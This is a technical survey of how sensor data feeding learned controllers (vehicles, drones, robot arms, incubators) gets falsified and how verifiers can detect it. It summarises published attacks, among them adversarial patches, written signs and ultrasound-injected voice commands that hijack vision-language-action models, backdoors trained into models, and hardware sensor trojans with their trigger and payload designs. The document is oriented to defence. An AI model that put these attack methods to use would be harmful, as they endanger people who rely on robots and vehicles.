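# Sensor trojans and the detection of falsified sensor data in learned controllers

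## How sensor data reaches a learned controller and where it can be falsified

Sensor data is falsified when an adversary causes it to misreport the physical world. This threatens any machine that acts on measurements. Learned controllers, which now run many robots, vehicles, drones and industrial plants, map sensor data to actions, and their developers trained some or all of that mapping on data. An adversary who controls the readings can steer the actions without tampering with the controller. One way to do this is with a sensor trojan, a hidden change to a sensor's hardware that leaves normal readings intact until a chosen signal activates it. Other attacks require no access to the machine, such as aiming radio waves at a thermometer's wiring or placing a printed pattern in front of a robot's camera. To detect falsified data, a defender compares the readings with something else, such as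 a physical model, a record of normal operation or another sensor, and decides how much disagreement is too much.

### From a physical quantity to an action

An incubator for newborn babies, for example, measures the temperature of its cabin and heats it accordingly. Its thermometer might be a thermistor, a piece of metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. The thermistor is the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. That signal is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it and a filter removes disturbances such as the hum of mains power. An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) then samples the voltage at intervals and turns each sample into a number. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", describes this chain for modern sensors in general. It adds the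 interface that passes the numbers on, and the power supply, through which interference can also enter.

Every part of the chain responds to more than its designers intended. Xiao and colleagues write the intended response as *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the physical stimulus and *y* the output. The real output is closer to *y* = *f*′(*x*) + *g*(*z*). The term *f*′(*x*) covers the right kind of stimulus at the wrong strength or frequency. For example, a microphone built for sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz also picks up ultrasound. The term *g*(*z*) covers a different kind of energy, as when modulated laser light produces a signal in the same microphone. The kind of energy that produced a signal cannot be determined from the digitized reading alone. The ADC adds another error by recording any frequency above half its sampling rate as a lower one. At 100 samples a second, it cannot distinguish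 a 101 Hz vibration from a 1 Hz vibration.

Few complex controllers use the sensor reading directly. A state estimator combines successive readings with a model of the machine to estimate its position, speed or temperature, and perception software turns camera images or laser returns into a description of the surroundings. The controller picks an action, an actuator (a heater, motor or valve) carries it out, and the action changes what the sensor measures next, forming a feedback loop. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) give notation for this loop in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. At step *k* the physical quantity is *z*ₖ, the sensor sends *y*ₖ, the controller computes a command *u*ₖ = *K*(*y*ₖ), and the actuator produces a physical change *v*ₖ. A sensor attack makes *y*ₖ differ from *z*ₖ. A controller that is working perfectly can then still do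 harm, because it computes its command from a false reading.

The loop can also enlarge an error. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots run by large pretrained models, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how a disturbed image changes a robot's movement, which changes the camera's viewpoint, so that the next image starts from a worse position. They conclude that the size of the original disturbance is a poor measure of the danger. But the loop also lets a defender compare sensor readings with the expected effects of the controller's commands. Urbina and colleagues note that if the controller opens an intake valve, the water in the tank should rise, and if the reported level stays the same, the control, the actuator or the sensor has a problem.

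### Modular and end-to-end control

The controller's design determines how much a verifier can inspect between sensor and action. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes the modular design that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share. Perception finds objects, localization estimates where the vehicle is, prediction extrapolates the movement of others, planning chooses a path and control follows it. Each module passes on a value that another program can read and check. There may be little time for checks, because a drone's innermost stabilising loop can run 400 times a second, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds per cycle.

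The intermediate values matter because a false reading does not always reach the controller. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which injected laser pulses create a phantom vehicle in the data of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. A phantom within five metres would trigger hard braking at once, but attackers have difficulty producing one against modern sensors. A phantom at medium range is easier to produce. If it persists from frame to frame, the tracking software treats it as a moving vehicle, the prediction module extends its path into a collision, and the car brakes. A verifier of a modular system can check the detection, the track and the predicted path separately and find where the phantom entered.

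An end-to-end policy maps sensor data to actions in one trained model. The main example in robotics is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes such a policy as π(*a*ₜ | *v*≤ₜ, *s*≤ₜ, *l*), the probability of action *a* at time *t*, given the images *v* so far, the instruction *l* and, in some models, proprioception *s*, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions and posture. A visual encoder converts the images into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a decoder produces motor commands. Many models produce a "chunk" of several future actions from a single observation, so one false image can affect every action in the chunk.

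Such a model may never produce an object list or a route. Liu and colleagues note that its world state and plan may exist only implicitly, whereas a robot with a separate planner produces an explicit plan that another program can check before the robot moves. A check can still use the model's input, output and internal activations, though the meaning of the activations is hard to establish. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a robot arm put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but in only 5 of 20 when a printed adversarial patch was in view. Comparing the camera's view with proprioception flagged all 20 attacked trials. This is thin evidence because the trials covered only one task and one type of patch. The sample is also small enough that, at 95 percent confidence, the detector could still miss about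 one such attack in seven.

Commercial systems can mix the two designs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, but argues that the contrast with Waymo is much exaggerated. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical representations, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces objects, their attributes and a map of the road as explicit values for validation while driving. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectories the model proposes.

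Explicit values help a verifier less than they seem to when the sensor data is false, because they are computed from that same data. A false lidar return produces a well-formed object list that contains a false object. Checks on the proposed action have the same weakness. A trajectory check can stop a car from driving into an obstacle it has detected, but it can do little about an obstacle that a falsified sensor has removed. Most of the effort has still gone into checks on actions. Of 61 defences that Liu and colleagues collected, 46 cover the interface where the model's output becomes action and 20 cover perception, although attacks on each appear in 29 of 58 attack records. These counts measure research interest, not how often attacks happen in practice.

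### Five places where data can be falsified

An attacker can intervene at five points on the path from the world to the controller's action: the scene, the signal, the sensor hardware, the data link and the model.

Falsifying the scene means arranging real objects so that a correctly working sensor delivers misleading data. The standard example is a printed patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a patch cut the success rate of a robot arm running OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The camera captured the patch accurately, but the model responded to it wrongly. Xiao and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey because the attacks exploit no weakness in the sensor, while Liu and colleagues count patches among attacks on perception and reserve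 a separate category for signs and labels that a robot reads correctly but should not obey.

Signal injection means sending light, sound or radio energy at a sensor so that it reports something false. Spoofing is signal injection that produces a plausible false value, rather than blinding or disabling the sensor. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates spoofing on a real infant incubator. The incubator's amplifier converted radio interference into a steady voltage, which passed through a filter designed to remove fluctuations, and the controller treated it as a temperature reading. From one to two metres away, the researchers made the incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C or cool it to 29 °C without setting off a temperature alarm.

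A sensor trojan is a modification to the sensor hardware. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built trojans into 14 sensors, each trojan with a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (what it then does to the readings).

False data injection alters readings on the data link between the sensor and the controller. Urbina and colleagues demonstrated it in a room-sized water treatment plant, where a controller starts adding acid when the reported pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. The plant's network did not authenticate messages, so the researchers could insert a device that reported a constantly high pH. The acid pump kept running, and the water became dangerously acidic. In a replay attack, a variant of false data injection, the attacker sends the controller recorded normal readings while the real system does something else.

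Cryptographic authentication protects the data link but little else. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that a sensor can remain vulnerable to injected signals even when cryptographic protocols protect its connection. Fu and Xu (2018) point out that a secure processor will sign false measurements as well as true ones. A valid signature shows only which device sent the measurement and that nobody changed it afterwards.

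Finally, an attacker can train a backdoor into the model, which is a hidden response to a trigger. The sensor readings may all be accurate, and the falsification occurs in how the model processes them. Liu and colleagues stress that good performance on ordinary tasks is not evidence that a model has no backdoor, because attackers optimise backdoors to preserve that performance.

### Detection terms, with a household thermostat

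Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and someone has tampered with its thermometer so that it reads low. The heating runs all evening and the room gets too warm, but the display still shows 20 °C. The owner has no second thermometer but knows that after so many hours of heating in this weather, the room should be at about 23 °C. That expectation is the baseline, the trusted reference for normal behaviour. The difference between the reading and the baseline value, here 3 degrees, is the residual. The owner decides to investigate whenever the residual exceeds 2 degrees, which makes 2 degrees the threshold.

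The rule can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. If the attacker shifts the reading by only 1.5 degrees, the room is too warm but no alarm follows. If someone leaves a window open, an accurate thermometer reads well below the prediction and the owner wrongly suspects it. Suppose the residuals were 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.1 degrees on four normal evenings, and 0.8, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.0 degrees on four evenings with the falsified thermometer. A threshold of 2 degrees catches two of the four attacks and causes one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.7 catches all four attacks but causes two false alarms.

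Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked input above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The eight evenings form 16 pairs of one attacked and one normal evening, and the attacked evening has the larger residual in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but the owner cannot use it to work out how often the alarm will go off at the threshold in use.

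Some false readings can be detected without an elaborate baseline. Fu and Xu show a thermocouple, another type of thermometer, that displayed −1409 °F under electromagnetic interference. Any range check would catch that reading, because it is far below absolute zero. The incubator attack is harder to detect because each falsified reading was a believable temperature.

Working sensors also trigger false alarms outside the laboratory. *Alaskan North Slope climate change just outran one of our tools to measure it* (Arndt, 2017) describes how the US climate agency's software compares each weather station with its neighbours to detect when a station has moved or changed equipment. At Utqiaġvik, on Alaska's Arctic coast, retreating sea ice had warmed the air so fast that the station's readings diverged from those of its neighbours. The software flagged the last 16 months of the station's data and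 dropped them from the analysis, although the readings were correct and the baseline no longer held.

### Faults, attacks and the verifier's task

A residual shows that a sensor reading and its prediction disagree, but not why. Tu and colleagues recount deaths and injuries of newborns whose incubators overheated after thermostat failures that involved no attacker. A thermometer stuck at a low value by a fault can produce the same record and the same overheating as one that an attacker holds at that value.

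Sensor faults and attacks differ in where the error comes from. The size and timing of a fault depend on wear, weather and chance, while an attacker chooses both. Fu and Xu note that the adversary controls the probability distribution of the errors and can also cause them after the system has passed verification. Much safety engineering assumes instead that nobody controls the errors. If two thermometers each fail independently on one day in a thousand, they fail together on one day in a million, and a designer may reasonably ignore the case. An attacker who can reach both can make them fail together on any day. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, lists ways in which protections against accidents have failed against attackers. In power grids, attackers can send false measurements that agree with one another, so the software that screens for bad data accepts them. In other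 systems, they can add errors that are too small for fault detection to pick up but that push the process into a dangerous state over a long period.

In the first few seconds after an alarm, it may hardly matter whether a fault or an attack caused it, since an incubator should stop relying on an untrustworthy thermometer either way. The cause matters a great deal when judging the evidence that a detector works, because catching a thousand random faults doesn't show that it can catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

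The verifier therefore has to judge whether *y*ₖ is close enough to *z*ₖ for the controller to act on. It never has *z*ₖ itself, only other measurements, the commands already given and knowledge of how the machine behaves. The first step is to list the attacks that the checks must catch, because a check that detects injected radio signals may be useless against a printed patch. The next is to inspect the sensors and the model before use for triggers that normal operation would not reveal. While the machine is running, the verifier needs a baseline that stays valid as conditions change, an alarm rule that still limits an attacker who knows it, and comparisons between sensors. Where doubt remains, the verifier can probe the suspect sensor. The machine's response to an alarm must be decided beforehand, and the complete detector must be tested against realistic attacks before anyone relies on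 it.

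## Listing the attacks the checks must catch

Each machine needs its own threat list. The verifier starts by listing every reading the controller uses, directly or indirectly. For example, a self-driving car may use its satellite position to correct the distortion that its own movement causes in lidar data, so a false position can also corrupt the lidar data. For each reading, the verifier records who could falsify it and from where, what error they could cause, how long they would have to sustain it, and how the machine would respond. The verifier also names a source of information that would contradict the false reading. If the verifier cannot name one, no later check will catch that attack, and the operator has to change the design or accept the risk.

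Which attackers belong on the list depends on what they can access. Sensor trojans and backdoors require access to the parts or the training data beforehand, and false data injection requires access to the machine's internal network. The attacks that follow require no access to the parts, the training data or the network.

### How outsiders falsify each kind of sensor

A satellite receiver, such as a GPS unit, works out its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. A spoofer transmits imitations, which must match the genuine signals in frequency, phase and timing. In a "carry-off" attack, the imitation starts in step with the genuine signals, gradually overpowers them and then shifts the computed position away from the true one, so the position never jumps suddenly. Zhang and colleagues report that attackers can often control the false position only to within metres, because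 of noise and because they rarely know the receiver's hardware in full. Most vehicles also combine satellite data with other sensors, which reduces the effect of spoofing. One attack in their survey avoids this by waiting for moments when the satellite position outweighs the other sensor data.

Lidar times the return of its own laser pulses. An attacker who fires pulses at the right moments can add a fake object or mask the returns from a real one. The attacker can reach only a narrow range of angles and insert a limited number of points. Nearby objects are especially hard to fake because a real one would return a dense cloud. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and check each return for a signature, but researchers have attacked some of these models too. Fog, heavy rain and snow hinder both the attacker and the sensor.

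Radar derives distance, speed and angle from radio echoes. False echoes can create an object, shift a real one or change its apparent direction, and a strong enough signal can hide an object by drowning out its echo. Tags made of specially engineered material can have similar effects without a transmitter. Signals weaken with distance, so the attacker must be fairly close. To move a false object convincingly, the attacker must also produce an unbroken sequence of matching echoes. These attacks matter because automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection depend on radar.

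Cameras can be attacked in more ways than any other sensor. A strong laser saturates the image chip, and a projector or infrared lamp adds features that are not in the scene. Many cameras read out an image row by row, so a rapidly switching laser leaves coloured stripes. Electromagnetic interference on the link between camera and processor can remove lines or splice parts of two images together. Sound can also blur a picture by shaking the motion sensor in the image stabiliser, which then compensates for movement that never happened. Light attacks require careful aim at a small lens that may be moving, and nearby objects are hard to disguise with light because they fill many pixels.

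Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation through tiny moving structures. Sound at a structure's resonant frequency makes it vibrate as if the machine were moving, and radio interference can create a similar signal in the wiring. Drones are most exposed because they use these readings to stay level. The source must be close and well aligned, and the sensor's mounting, damping or shielding can defeat the attack. Some flight controllers carry several inertial units with different resonances, so one tone does not affect them all in the same way.

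Some of these attacks only destroy data. A blinded camera or a jammed radar is easy to notice, but these attacks still belong on the list because the attacker may only want to stop the machine.

### Objects, patches and writing in the scene

An attacker can arrange the scene in advance and be miles away when the machine arrives. Zhang and colleagues' examples include specially shaped objects that lidar and camera detectors miss, and ordinary cardboard or signs that make a lidar model mislabel its surroundings. An attacker can also drive a real car along a path that makes the victim's software predict the wrong movement.

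The attacker's main practical difficulty is that the pattern is fixed in advance, while the machine's position changes. According to Liu and colleagues, the pattern has to keep working despite partial obstruction, the robot's own movement, the camera's automatic exposure, and changes in angle, distance and light. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over many simulated views.

Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues designed a single patch to work against VLA models whose architecture the attacker does not know. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* measured how well such attacks carry over to other tasks in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of robot-arm tasks. A patch optimised on one group reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0–7% across all four,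 and that of π0, another openly available VLA model, to 8–40%. Adding a false second robot arm to the view left OpenVLA with 1–7% and π0 with 25–61%.

An attacker may need only light. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) used targeted illumination to disrupt VLA models' tasks. The usual remedy is to train on attacked images, but according to the paper's subtitle, robustness to illumination leaves the models "blind to color".

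The list needs a separate entry for written text. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes text that an attacker places where a camera will see it and that the model then treats as an instruction. The method selects the wording and location without access to the model's internals. Comparing sensors would not reveal the attack, because the text is really there. The check has to establish whether the instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

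### Following an error to its consequence

Many false readings do no harm because a later module filters them out. Zhang and colleagues use a System Error Propagation Graph, a diagram method they developed from 121 papers on attacks and defences, to trace how far errors travel. Its nodes stand for attacks, errors inside the system, and physical impacts such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold before the error can pass.

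The nodes also have a precision attribute, which describes how closely the attacker controls the error, and a continuity attribute, which describes how consistently the error lasts. Low continuity means a single frame, medium means several frames with gaps, and high means every frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets medium continuity at best. Other attributes record the size of the error, whether it moves and how far from the vehicle it appears.

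The phantom vehicle in lidar data shows how the conditions work. The direct path from false detection to braking usually fails at its last link, which requires the distance attribute to be close. The path through tracking and prediction starts with a moving phantom at medium distance and medium continuity, which is enough for the link to tracking. The tracker bridges the gaps between frames, raising continuity to the high level that the link to prediction requires. Prediction then changes the distance from medium to close, which meets the condition for hard braking.

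Both paths also depend on the system giving the lidar more weight than the camera, which shows an empty road. Researchers have seldom tested that condition. Only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localization were tested against a system with sensor fusion. The other 55 may or may not work against a vehicle that combines its sensors, so a verifier should list them with that outcome marked as unknown.

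Small software choices can also stop an error. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, includes a neural predictor that researchers have attacked, but uses it only when the other vehicle is close and the road lacks clear lane markings. Apollo also makes no prediction for an object that is barely moving, which would defeat a published attack that depends on a parked car appearing to pull out.

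Zhang and colleagues also used the graph to look for attacks that nobody had studied, and tried three on recorded driving data. In one, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the system stopped predicting the car's movement. In another, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and a detector that fuses camera and lidar data missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They introduced these errors in software, so the experiments do not show whether an attacker could cause them through a real sensor. The results are still a good reason to list wrong labels and late data alongside false objects and positions.

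The graphs organise expert judgement and involve no calculation. Two experts drew each graph separately, then reconciled their versions. When 15 researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving and controllers built on foundation models, where many of the intermediate nodes may not exist.

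### Attacks on learned controllers in operation

The practical way to find out how false data affects an end-to-end controller is to falsify its inputs while it drives. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this in the driving simulator CARLA with two learned driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both agents combine cameras and lidar, but the researchers falsified only the camera images. One attack imitated the blur that sound causes in a stabilised camera, and another imitated the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference causes. A third added ghost objects through small changes to the image data, which assumes an attacker who can alter that data directly. The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, and each attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

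The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. With every frame blurred, their scores fell to 0.13 and 1.5, and Transfuser had 11 collisions before it got stuck. Blurring every eleventh frame, less than twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36, with two collisions, but Interfuser's only to 70. Modular systems often smooth over errors this brief. The verifier of an end-to-end controller should therefore not assume that an attack must be nearly continuous to succeed.

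The results for the other two attacks are erratic. Severe interference in every frame kept Transfuser from completing even 1% of the route, yet the same interference in every fourth frame left its score at 100. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine interference runs but lower in the clean run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The paper gives one score per setting, all on the same 1,130-metre route, and the authors acknowledge that a slight change in steering can alter the traffic later in the run. Single scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking the attacks. Infractions are a little more informative, since Interfuser committed none in its clean run and at least one in six of the nine interference runs, though it also drove further in those six.

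Sahu and colleagues then trained a detector that compares the overlapping views of three cameras across two successive frames. It made no mistakes on 4,450 samples from a different route. The test was easy in that the detector had trained on the same three attacks and the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The sample is also too small to establish the false alarm rate. At 95% confidence, no errors on 1,780 clean samples is compatible with a rate as high as one false alarm in about 600 frames, or two a minute at this frame rate.

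In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated six camera attacks, each at three strengths, and two microphone attacks in LIBERO. They tested OpenVLA, its variant OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. They then attacked a real robot arm with lasers, a projector, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound while it picked up and placed blocks, with ten trials per attack and model.

In simulation, OpenVLA completed no tasks under the strongest laser blinding or blur. The two π0 models seemed much more robust in simulation, but they were not on the real arm. The simulated figures in this table are averages over the four task groups at the strongest setting.

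| Camera attack | π0, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-fast, simulated | π0-fast, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 86% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 0 of 10 |
| Light projection | 91% | 1 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 93% | 6 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic image splicing | 76% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour strips | 76% | 3 of 10 | 78% | 0 of 10 |
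| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 of 10 | 68% | 0 of 10 |

Lu, Chen and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned, which is fair for OpenVLA under camera attacks but hard to defend for the π0 models. Ten trials are few, but ten failures in a row would be unlikely if π0-fast had a true success rate above about 26%, and its simulated rate under light projection was 84%. The real arm performed a different task, which the models learned from only an hour of demonstrations, and this may explain part of the gap. Even so, a verifier who relied on the simulation would have ruled out attacks that made the real robot fail. The failures included dropped objects, collisions, wrong grasps and erratic movement.

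The microphone results extend the list of attacks to any sensor that carries instructions. An attacker can inject speech with ultrasound that people nearby cannot hear. When Lu, Chen and colleagues added a command not to move, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to between 0% and 7% in simulation and to zero on the real arm, while π0 still completed nine of ten real trials. They attribute such differences to how closely each model follows instructions, so a model that follows them more closely may be easier to hijack by voice.

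They also retrained the models with attacked images mixed in. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under medium blur from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the tasks, and lowered performance on clean images by about 3% across the models. Such retraining reduces the damage but gives the operator no way to detect an attack in progress.

### Positioning interference at sea and in the air

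Of the sensors discussed here, only satellite positioning is routinely falsified outside the laboratory. Reports of "interference" often don't distinguish jamming from spoofing. Jamming overpowers the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position or becomes unreliable. Spoofing makes the receiver accept a false position.

Most of the recent reports from aircraft in northern Europe concern jamming. On 9 November 2026, interference affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and the North Sea, including seven on approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. All seven landed safely with the controllers' help. Dutch air traffic control called deliberate jamming plausible. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, infers in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) that Russian warships were responsible. In *GPS jamming hits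 northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) reports that a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio and climb again, but landed on time after switching to another runway and direction.

Spoofing has left clearer traces at sea, because ships broadcast the positions their receivers report. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes a Georgia Institute of Technology study of broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels. The researchers found 31 areas of persistent abnormality, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of large-scale spoofing. Some ships appeared to make physically impossible movements, which a simple speed check would catch. The study also found spoofing in the Red Sea in the months before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. RNTF notes that others have attributed the grounding to spoofing,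 but earlier spoofing in the region does not by itself establish the cause.

Other cases are harder to classify. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an event involving seven ships approaching Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026, which the title calls only "interference". Totals are also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN aviation agency counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. The two bodies must be counting different things, so a verifier can't use either number as a rate to plan with.

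People were in command of these aircraft and ships, and RNTF's accounts mention no learned controller. The incidents show that a machine may encounter jamming or spoofing in ordinary operation, possibly from a transmitter aimed at someone else, but they are not evidence of how a learned controller would respond. At Schiphol and Kuopio, pilots and air traffic controllers had other ways to land the aircraft, and a delivery robot may have no equivalent.

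### A threat list for one delivery robot

This example uses an imaginary robot that carries groceries along pavements at walking pace. It has a satellite receiver, a lidar, a stabilised camera, an inertial sensor and sensors that count wheel turns. A learned model chooses its speed and steering. The access and error columns below follow from the physics described above, but the continuity and consequence columns are initial judgements that the verifier would need to test on the robot.

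| Attack | Attacker's access | Error | Continuity needed | Consequence | Check that could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite spoofing | Transmitter within radio range | Position drifts by metres | High | Robot enters the road or goes to the wrong address | Distance and turns from wheel and inertial sensors |
| Satellite jamming | Transmitter within radio range | No position | High | Robot stops or navigates less accurately | Loss of signal at the receiver |
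| Lidar phantom | Laser with a clear view of the robot | Obstacle that is not there | Medium | Robot stops, possibly on a crossing | Camera view of clear ground |
| Lidar object removal | Laser with a clear view of the robot | Missing pedestrian | High | Collision | Camera view of the pedestrian |
| Sound aimed at the camera stabiliser | Sound source nearby | Blurred images | Medium, perhaps less | Erratic steering | Image movement that wheel sensors contradict |
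| Sound aimed at the inertial sensor | Sound source very close | Turn that did not happen | Medium to high | Robot veers off course | Wheel sensors, or a second inertial unit with another resonance |
| Printed patch | A few minutes on the route beforehand | Model misreads an accurate image | High while in view | Wrong steering | Separate obstacle check that uses only lidar |
| Written instruction | A few minutes on the route beforehand | Model takes a sign as a command | Low | Detour or refusal to move | Comparison with the delivery order |
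| Sensor trojan | Parts supplier or repair shop | Whatever the payload produces | Attacker's choice | Any of the above | Inspection before use, then other sensors |
| Backdoor | Training data or model files | Wrong response to accurate readings | While the trigger is present | Any of the above | Tests of the model before use |
| False data injection | Internal network | Any value, including replayed normal readings | Attacker's choice | Any of the above | Message authentication, or a probe that old data cannot answer |

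The entries in the consequence column depend on where the robot is. A phantom obstacle delays the grocery delivery on a quiet pavement but leaves the robot standing in traffic on a crossing, so the verifier should split that row and give the crossing priority. The last column also contains hidden dependencies, since both lidar rows rely on the camera and three other rows rely on the wheel sensors. An attacker who can reach both the lidar and the camera can falsify the lidar reading and defeat the check on it.

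Software updates can change the entries even when the hardware stays the same. If a new release keeps a vanished pedestrian in the robot's memory for two seconds instead of half a second, a lidar attacker must hide that person for longer, and the continuity entry is out of date.

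## Inspecting sensors and models for hidden triggers before use

An attacker has to install a sensor trojan or a backdoor before the machine starts work, so the verifier has a chance to find it in advance. An ordinary acceptance test won't find it, because it checks the output of a part or model on the kind of input it will receive in service. The payload does nothing until the trigger appears, so the output is correct and the part or model passes.

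Testing more ordinary inputs barely improves the chance of finding a trigger. If a fraction *q* of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, *N* test inputs will include it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, and the attacker chooses a trigger for which *q* is close to zero. Wang and colleagues give the example of a digital chip triggered by one randomly chosen 1,024-bit input, which no feasible amount of random testing would hit.

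Attackers have fewer triggers to choose from with sensors. A few analogue components can't detect a 1,024-bit pattern in a noisy voltage, so the trigger has to be simple, such as a strong tone outside the range the sensor normally encounters. An inspector is more likely to find a simple trigger, but ordinary background noise is also more likely to activate it by accident, which may expose the trojan.

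### How a sensor trojan works

Most earlier hardware trojans were digital. Some added logic gates to a chip, while others changed the chemical treatment of its transistors without adding parts. In 2016, Yang and colleagues built A2, a malicious processor that used a capacitor instead of a digital counter to track trigger events. A2 still needed a specially written program to trigger it, and its payload changed a privilege setting inside the processor. SenTrojan, designed by Wang and colleagues, needs no software access because its trigger is a physical signal from outside.

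The attacker works somewhere in the supply chain. A designer can alter the choice of components, a chip factory can change the layout, and an assembler or repair technician can swap a part. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker adds no processor or microcontroller, because it would look out of place in a sensor's analogue circuitry. The attacker is therefore limited to small, common parts such as resistors, capacitors, diodes and simple switches.

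They describe two designs. The "logic-rule-driven" trojan, called a logic trojan below, adds a monitoring circuit beside the sensor's normal signal path. The circuit draws so little current that normal readings hardly change. It checks whether the incoming signal has the chosen frequency or strength, and whether it lasts longer than it normally would in a factory test. Stricter versions require several features together or in a fixed order. Once the conditions are met, a switch replaces the true reading with another. If the sensor doesn't respond to any signal that is easy to send from a distance, the attacker can add a second detector, such as a light-sensitive part inside a thermometer.

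The "physical-effect-driven" trojan has no monitoring circuit. The attacker changes or adds a single component so that the sensor's own imperfections produce a false reading. An amplifier, for example, cannot output a voltage outside certain limits. If the limits are +3 and −3 units and a strong vibration drives the signal between +4 and −4, the amplifier clips both sides equally. The average stays at zero, and the filter that follows removes the disturbance. If the attacker lowers the upper limit to +2, the clipped signal alternates between +2 and −3 and averages −0.5. The filter passes this steady error on as a genuine reading. Normal signals between −1 and +1 never reach either limit, so they come through unchanged.

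The payload can take three forms. Static spoofing holds the sensor's output at a preset value, and can continue after the trigger stops, until someone resets the sensor. Dynamic spoofing makes the output follow a signal that the attacker varies over time. The third form permanently disables the sensor by short-circuiting it or repeatedly forcing it into protective shutdown.

### Laboratory results

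Wang and colleagues fitted trojans to 14 commercial sensors and tried each trigger 50 times. The sensors cover 13 models because one microphone model was fitted with both trojan designs. In this table, "similarity" is 100% minus the average relative difference between the altered sensor's readings and a clean sensor's readings.

| Sensor | Design | Trigger success | Similarity | Effect when triggered |
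|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (3) | Logic | 82–100% | 99.4–99.9% | Reads near-darkness, or burns out |
| Temperature (2) | Logic, with added light detector | 96–100% | 97.8–99.0% | Reads a fixed low temperature |
| Microphone (2) | Logic | 96–98% | 99.7–99.9% | Outputs silence |
| Infrared motion (2) | Logic, with added microphone | 94–96% | 100% | Misses a person or reports one who is not there |
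| Brake-pedal pressure (1) | Logic, with added microphone | 96% | 99.3% | Reads zero |
| Microphone (1) | Physical effect | 100% | 99.8% | Outputs a spoken command sent as ultrasound |
| Tilt (2) | Physical effect | 98–100% | 99.2–99.4% | Angle wrong by up to 26° on one model, 159° on the other |
| Temperature (1) | Physical effect | 96% | 99.1% | Reads up to 11.6 °C low or 27.1 °C high |

Some of these sensors already had a weakness that the trojan enlarged. At the same power, ultrasound could silence one microphone from 0.5 metres away without a trojan and from 5.1 metres away with one. The last thermometer in the table differed from the comparison version only in having longer wires. Radio interference could shift the comparison version's reading by at most 5.6 °C.

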